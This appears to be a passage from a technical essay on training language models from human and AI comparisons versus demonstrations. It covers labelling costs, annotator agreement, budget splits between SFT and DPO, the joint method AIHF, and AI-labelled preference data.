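*Learning from Failures*, published in October 2025, tests whether a reward improves when training concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong or can barely separate. It uses 20,000 pairs of outputs for each model. One output in each pair comes from a language model trained to avoid toxic language, and the other comes from the same model before that training. The method labels the trained model's output as better without anyone comparing the two.

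The reward has two parts: one learns from all the pairs, and the other learns only from the failures, with a stricter loss. One version counts a pair as a failure if the reward doesn't score the preferred output far enough above the other. Another version uses toxicity labels and counts a pair as a failure if the reward gives either output a score with the wrong sign.

On 10,000 online comments, the version without labels was 82.5% accurate, against 77.0% for standard maximum entropy IRL. It correctly classified 1,001 comments that the standard method got wrong, and misclassified 457 that the standard method got right. The gain was much smaller for threats, where the corresponding counts were 31 and 24. In a separate experiment, a small language model retrained with the reward from the version without labels produced toxic outputs about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a standard IRL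 reward and 4% for the original toxicity classifier.

The next table shows how well each reward separates toxic from non-toxic outputs, and how far its scores are from the classifier's. The first measure, AUC, is the probability that a non-toxic output scores higher than a toxic one. The second is the distance between the reward's scores and the classifier's after removing differences in scale, so lower is better.

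| Reward | AUC | Distance from the classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Max-margin, failures found without labels | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Max-margin, failures found with labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

*Learning from Failures* states that the version without labels comes closest to the true reward, but these figures show the opposite. That version separates toxic outputs from the rest better than the standard methods do, but its scores are a worse guide to how toxic each output is. One likely reason is that some pairs are close because the outputs are about equally good, so demanding a wide gap between them exaggerates a small difference. Labels help avoid this by showing which close cases are real mistakes.

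The method also depended on having enough bad examples. Many pairs contained two harmless outputs, which provide little information about toxicity. In experiments that varied the share of pairs in which a toxic output lost to a non-toxic one, all the methods did worse as that share fell. With very few such pairs, concentrating on failures gave no advantage and sometimes made the reward slightly worse.

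## What comparisons cost and what they add

Comparisons can show a model which of two mistakes is worse, information that good examples alone don't provide. Whether they are worth buying depends on how much a judgement costs compared with a demonstration, and these prices vary widely with the kind of work.

### The price of a label

Comparisons are cheap when people only have to glance at two outputs and click. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one cent for each comparison of two chatbot answers. Such low prices can reflect underpaid work. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports paying workers $1.45 for 20 two-way choices, which were expected to take 10 minutes but took 26 on average. At the intended wage of $8.70 an hour,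 each choice would have cost about 19 cents instead of 7.

Comparisons take longer when the material is harder. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people took 8 to 14 seconds to compare two paintings. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), where people compared answers about very long videos, the median time was 7 to 11 minutes, apparently for each pair, even though software had already found the relevant moments. At the average pay of $8.23 an hour, each judgement cost $0.96 to $1.51, and three people judged each pair.

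The best figures for professional work come from OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as law and nursing, together with an experienced professional's finished work. On 220 of these tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt. At median wages, that comes to an estimated $361 and $86, though Patwardhan and colleagues say these amounts are probably too low for people with so much experience.

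For shorter texts, *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites older estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example and $0.67 for a human comparison. It also reports what it cost to have GPT-4o write and judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The table shows what $100,000 would buy at each price.

| Kind of data | One demonstration | One comparison | $100,000 buys |
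|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work by experts | $361 | $86 | 277 demonstrations or 1,162 comparisons |
| Short texts by hired annotators | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 | 100,000–200,000 demonstrations or 149,000 comparisons |
| School mathematics by GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 43 million demonstrations or 91 million comparisons |

A comparison costs about a quarter as much as a demonstration for professional work, but about the same for short texts.

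The table counts one judgement per pair, but careful datasets use several. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of chatbot answers and write a sentence or two justifying their choice. Their 40,476 comparisons required at least 121,000 judgements, from more than 6,400 annotators. With three experts per pair, $100,000 would buy 387 professional comparisons, not many more than the 277 demonstrations. But good demonstrations need checking too. The $361 per demonstration doesn't include the human reviews of each GDPval task, which averaged five.

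### Judging without being able to produce

People can often compare outputs they couldn't make. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Few people could have worked out how to move the robot's joints. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared videos of a robot pressing a button or opening a door. Each person judged 50 pairs per task, using only a written description of the task.

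The advantage is smaller when judging takes the same knowledge as producing. The GDPval judges worked in the same occupations as the people they judged, and they still needed more than a quarter of the time it took to do the work. Even that may be too little time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which re-examines claims about how much time AI saves, points out that any review of limited length misses some errors. If a judge overlooks a wrong figure in a polished report and prefers it to a plain but correct one, the label trains the model to favor appearance over accuracy.

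In other fields, the good work already exists. A hospital with years of prescriptions doesn't have to pay anyone to write them, but it would have to pay doctors to read the patients' records and rank alternative treatments. Someone who wants a model to imitate their emails already has a folder full of demonstrations. The $361 then falls to the cost of obtaining and selecting the examples, and a comparison costs more than a demonstration. To learn one person's writing style, a model may also need fewer demonstrations than comparisons, since Shaikh and colleagues found demonstrations about ten times as sample-efficient.

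### How often judges agree

Two GDPval experts agreed on which output was better 71% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a better output and that each expert independently picks it with probability $p$. Two experts then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71, \qquad \text{which gives } p \approx 0.82.$$

A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. With $100,000, a developer could buy 1,162 single judgements, about 205 of them wrong, or 387 majority verdicts, about 32 of them wrong. This calculation counts every disagreement as an error, although some disagreements are about taste.

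People are also inconsistent when they judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had asked before, with one answer drawing on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though the groups contained only 46 and 29 pairs. The researchers concluded that the slight preferences were too unreliable to use. After they removed these, along with ties and careless work, 291 of the original 972 judgements remained, so each usable judgement cost more than three times as much as each judgement collected.

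Annotators look more consistent when they see a pair again sooner. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators who were shown the same pairs of paintings again made the same choice 78% to 93% of the time, but sometimes after as few as ten other pairs.

High agreement can also come from filtering. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But they first kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair, and discarded the pair if even those differed widely. The kappa is therefore evidence that the published labels are consistent, but not that two annotators picked at random would usually agree.

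A narrower question can produce much more agreement. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, people agreed 99.8% of the time on whether an output met a pass-or-fail criterion. The tasks differ from GDPval's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that experts mostly see the same strengths and faults and disagree about how to weigh them. However, someone has to write the criteria, which provide information that a simple preference doesn't.

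### Two good outputs or two bad ones

Wu and colleagues argue that comparing two good pictures teaches the model little, and comparing two bad ones gives it nothing to imitate. They don't train on different kinds of pairs to test this, but the Bradley–Terry model shows where the argument holds.

When the polite letter's reward exceeds the curt one's by 1.5, about 82% of people choose it, and a majority of five people will choose it about 95% of the time. If two good letters differ by only 0.2, about 55% of people choose the better one, so a single label is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip. A majority vote would then need about 270 people to be right 95% of the time.

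A reward model can learn a slight preference from many pairs, even if each pair has only one label. If people slightly prefer letters that propose a definite new deadline, for example, that preference will show up across thousands of pairs. Once a model writes good letters, fine distinctions like this are most of what it has left to learn. It gains nothing from another comparison between a polite letter and a rude one, although that label costs as much as one for a closer pair.

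How much a comparison contributes to training depends on the difference between the outputs, not on how good they both are. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026) observe in *SPROUT* that a group of images contributes little when all of them are strong or all are weak. But their training method subtracts each group's average score, so two excellent images contribute as much as an excellent one and a poor one if the difference in scores is the same. They predict from a prompt's text how much its images will change the model, and favour prompts with large predicted changes. With this selection, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached the final score of random selection in about 44% as many training iterations. The scores came from an automatic test of whether images match their prompts, so the result concerns the training signal and not the value of human labels.

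Comparing two bad outputs doesn't show what a good one looks like, so a model trained only on such pairs could learn to write the less bad answer. But these pairs do show which bad output is worse, information that good examples lack. For example, when someone asks how to break into a stranger's car, a comparison can show that full instructions are worse than a vague hint. Many such pairs could help a reward model learn how much worse the instructions are.

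Dataset builders sometimes throw this information away. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both answers as invalid, and discarded any pair that even one annotator marked this way. This avoids the problem that Wu and colleagues describe, but the developer has still paid for the judgements.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Most experiments give each method the data it was designed for, regardless of what the data cost. Raghavendra and colleagues instead fixed the budget and varied how much of it went to each kind of data. They trained models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on summarization, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics. They tested budgets of up to 20,000 examples, of which demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none. They used SFT on the demonstrations and then DPO on the comparisons, the order that OpenAI's InstructGPT helped make standard in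 2022.

When both kinds of data cost the same, SFT alone did best with fewer than about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, a greater share of comparisons generally gave better results. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model usually answers in a word or two, and the DPO loss penalizes moving far from that behavior. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO raised performance on mathematics benchmarks by 15% to 20%.

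One test question shows what each kind of data contributed. In it, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, one priced at $33 and the other at twice as much. The correct price for the boots is $104.

| Training | What the model did |
|---|---|
| None | Answered $200 without any reasoning |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Set out clear steps but subtracted the five dollars, giving $94 |
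| 10,000 comparisons | Wrote steps that repeated themselves without reaching an answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Set out clear steps and answered $104 |

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price of a demonstration from ten times that of a comparison to one fifth. After some initial SFT, comparisons were still the better purchase unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper. The exception for small budgets could matter for expert work, because $100,000 buys at most 1,162 professional comparisons. But results from school mathematics are a poor guide to how many examples a lawyer's or a nurse's work would need.

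The mathematics comparisons also had two advantages that their price doesn't reflect. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it scored the solutions. The solutions also came from a model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so even the runs without demonstrations benefited indirectly from those. The study didn't include any method that generates its own negatives, so it leaves open whether the same money would achieve more if spent on demonstrations used with SPIN or a trained judge.

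### Learning from both at once

Training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards can give a few noisy comparisons too much influence. Suppose that 90 of an expert's 100 letters are polite, so that after SFT the model writes politely 90% of the time. The developer then collects four comparisons between a polite and a curt letter, and by chance the polite one wins only once. The reward that fits these labels gives the polite letter odds of 1 to 3 of winning. Training on that reward with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the model's odds of writing politely by 1/3, from 9 to 3, so it now writes politely only 75% of the time.

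Li and colleagues propose to fit one reward to both datasets:

$$\max_\phi\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$ under a KL penalty, and $w$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. The method, called AIHF, works like the one in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, but each reward update also raises the winning answer's score relative to the losing answer's.

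In the example, the joint method in effect pools the votes. The polite letter gets 90 votes from the demonstrations and one from the comparisons, out of 104, so the model writes politely 87.5% of the time. Pooling reduces noise, but it treats writing a letter and choosing one as the same kind of evidence. A person who writes curtly when busy might still prefer the polite letter every time.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model using 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. A separate reward model scored the results. SPIN used only the demonstrations, so its score is the same in both columns.

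| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.463 | 0.474 |
| SPIN | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| RLHF | 0.710 | 0.896 |
| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.752 | 0.798 |
| AIHF | 1.167 | 1.190 |

Doubling the comparisons helped RLHF considerably but AIHF hardly at all, which suggests that AIHF, the joint method, was already getting much of the same information from the demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show which kind of data to buy, though, because the demonstrations were the winning answers from other comparisons in the same data, and buying them would have meant buying those comparisons too. It only shows which method uses the data better.

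The advantage was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which learned from 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. Its average on the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests rose from 59.5 to 60.4 with SPIN, 63.2 with DPO and 64.8 with AIHF. Adding the SFT and DPO losses gave 64.3, so most of the benefit of combining the data didn't require AIHF's more elaborate procedure.

Li and colleagues also compared the reward model from joint training with one trained on comparisons alone. Joint training raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on the safety part barely changed, from 63.7% to 64.0%, perhaps because the added demonstrations were again ordinary dialogues.

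### Costs that move elsewhere

A method that needs only good examples saves the cost of judgements but spends more on computing. Plain SFT costs about $0.000175 per example, because Raghavendra and colleagues could rent a suitable processor for $1.75 an hour and fine-tune a model on 10,000 examples in about an hour. (They print $0.00001, which doesn't match their own figures.) If generating negatives and training a judge made this a hundred times as expensive, the computing would still cost less than two cents per demonstration, compared with $0.67 for a human comparison. But that would be about 16 times the cost of a comparison labelled by GPT-4o. Avoiding comparisons to save money therefore makes most sense when the alternative is to pay people.

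Generating images adds further computation. Diffusion-DRO samples a new image for every training example, or 409,600 images over its 1,600 updates, and each image takes up to 20 denoising steps. SFT on the same demonstrations generates no images. Training image models with rewards has a similar overhead. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, generating and scoring images took about 56% of each iteration's time.

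Joint and adversarial methods also need memory for another network. Li and colleagues couldn't run the full version of AIHF on their 7-billion-parameter model with eight large processors, so they replaced the reinforcement learning step with repeated rounds of DPO. RAL worked best with judges several times the size of the model. In the FAIL and PARED experiments, training a judge did only modestly better than DPO with self-generated negatives.

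Choosing the demonstrations also takes human judgement. Diffusion-DRO relied on HPSv2, and therefore on human comparisons, to pick its 500 images. A developer who hires an editor to choose demonstrations pays for that judgement too, although the dataset records only the examples the editor chose.

### Comparisons labelled by AI

A comparison costs about $0.0011 from GPT-4o and $0.67 from a human, which is about 600 times more. The gap can be smaller for simpler labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents, about 80 times more than one from GPT-5.2, at about a tenth of a cent. The low price of AI labels weakens the financial case for learning from good examples alone.

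But labels from a model carry over its mistakes and biases. Wang and colleagues point out that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 is limited by that model's accuracy, which was 86.0% on RewardBench. They also note that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. OpenAI's terms may also restrict commercial use of the labels. Demonstrations may have the same problems, because the "expert" who writes them is sometimes a model such as GPT-4, as Zeng and colleagues note.

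*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that AI judges chose personalized answers much more often than users did. With ordinary instructions, users preferred the answer that drew on their personal information 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%. A language model acting as judge matched the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and off-the-shelf reward models averaged 58.8%. A chatbot trained on the AI judges' labels would learn to bring up personal details more often than its users want. A small model trained on the users' own comparisons matched their preferences 72.8% of the time.

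An imperfect judge can still be useful for training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using different AI graders to check the answers against lists of criteria. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. On average, models trained with the Gemma grader scored within about one point of those trained with the best grader tested. But the weakest graders did real harm, and one small model ended up scoring well below where it had started. Other AI models did the final scoring, so the results wouldn't reveal a preference that all the AI judges shared. Several of the researchers, including Plesner, also work for Handshake AI, a data company.

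A developer can also use a few human labels to produce many more. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes training a small language model on some human comparisons and using it to label the rest, with less weight on low-confidence labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tests a similar idea. Four people compared a model trained on propagated labels with one trained on 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many human judgements as the first model used. They preferred the model trained on propagated labels in 76.2% of 250 comparisons. This result is for IPO, a relative of DPO that was less sensitive to errors in the labels. It suggests that many of the original labels were noisy and that buying more of them would have been a poor use of money.

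People and AI can also label together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several ways of labelling with a set of preferences that people had carefully verified.

| Who labelled | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| AI guided by people, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

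AI alone fell 6 points short of people on objective questions and 13 points short on subjective ones, where a developer can't check the label against a known answer.
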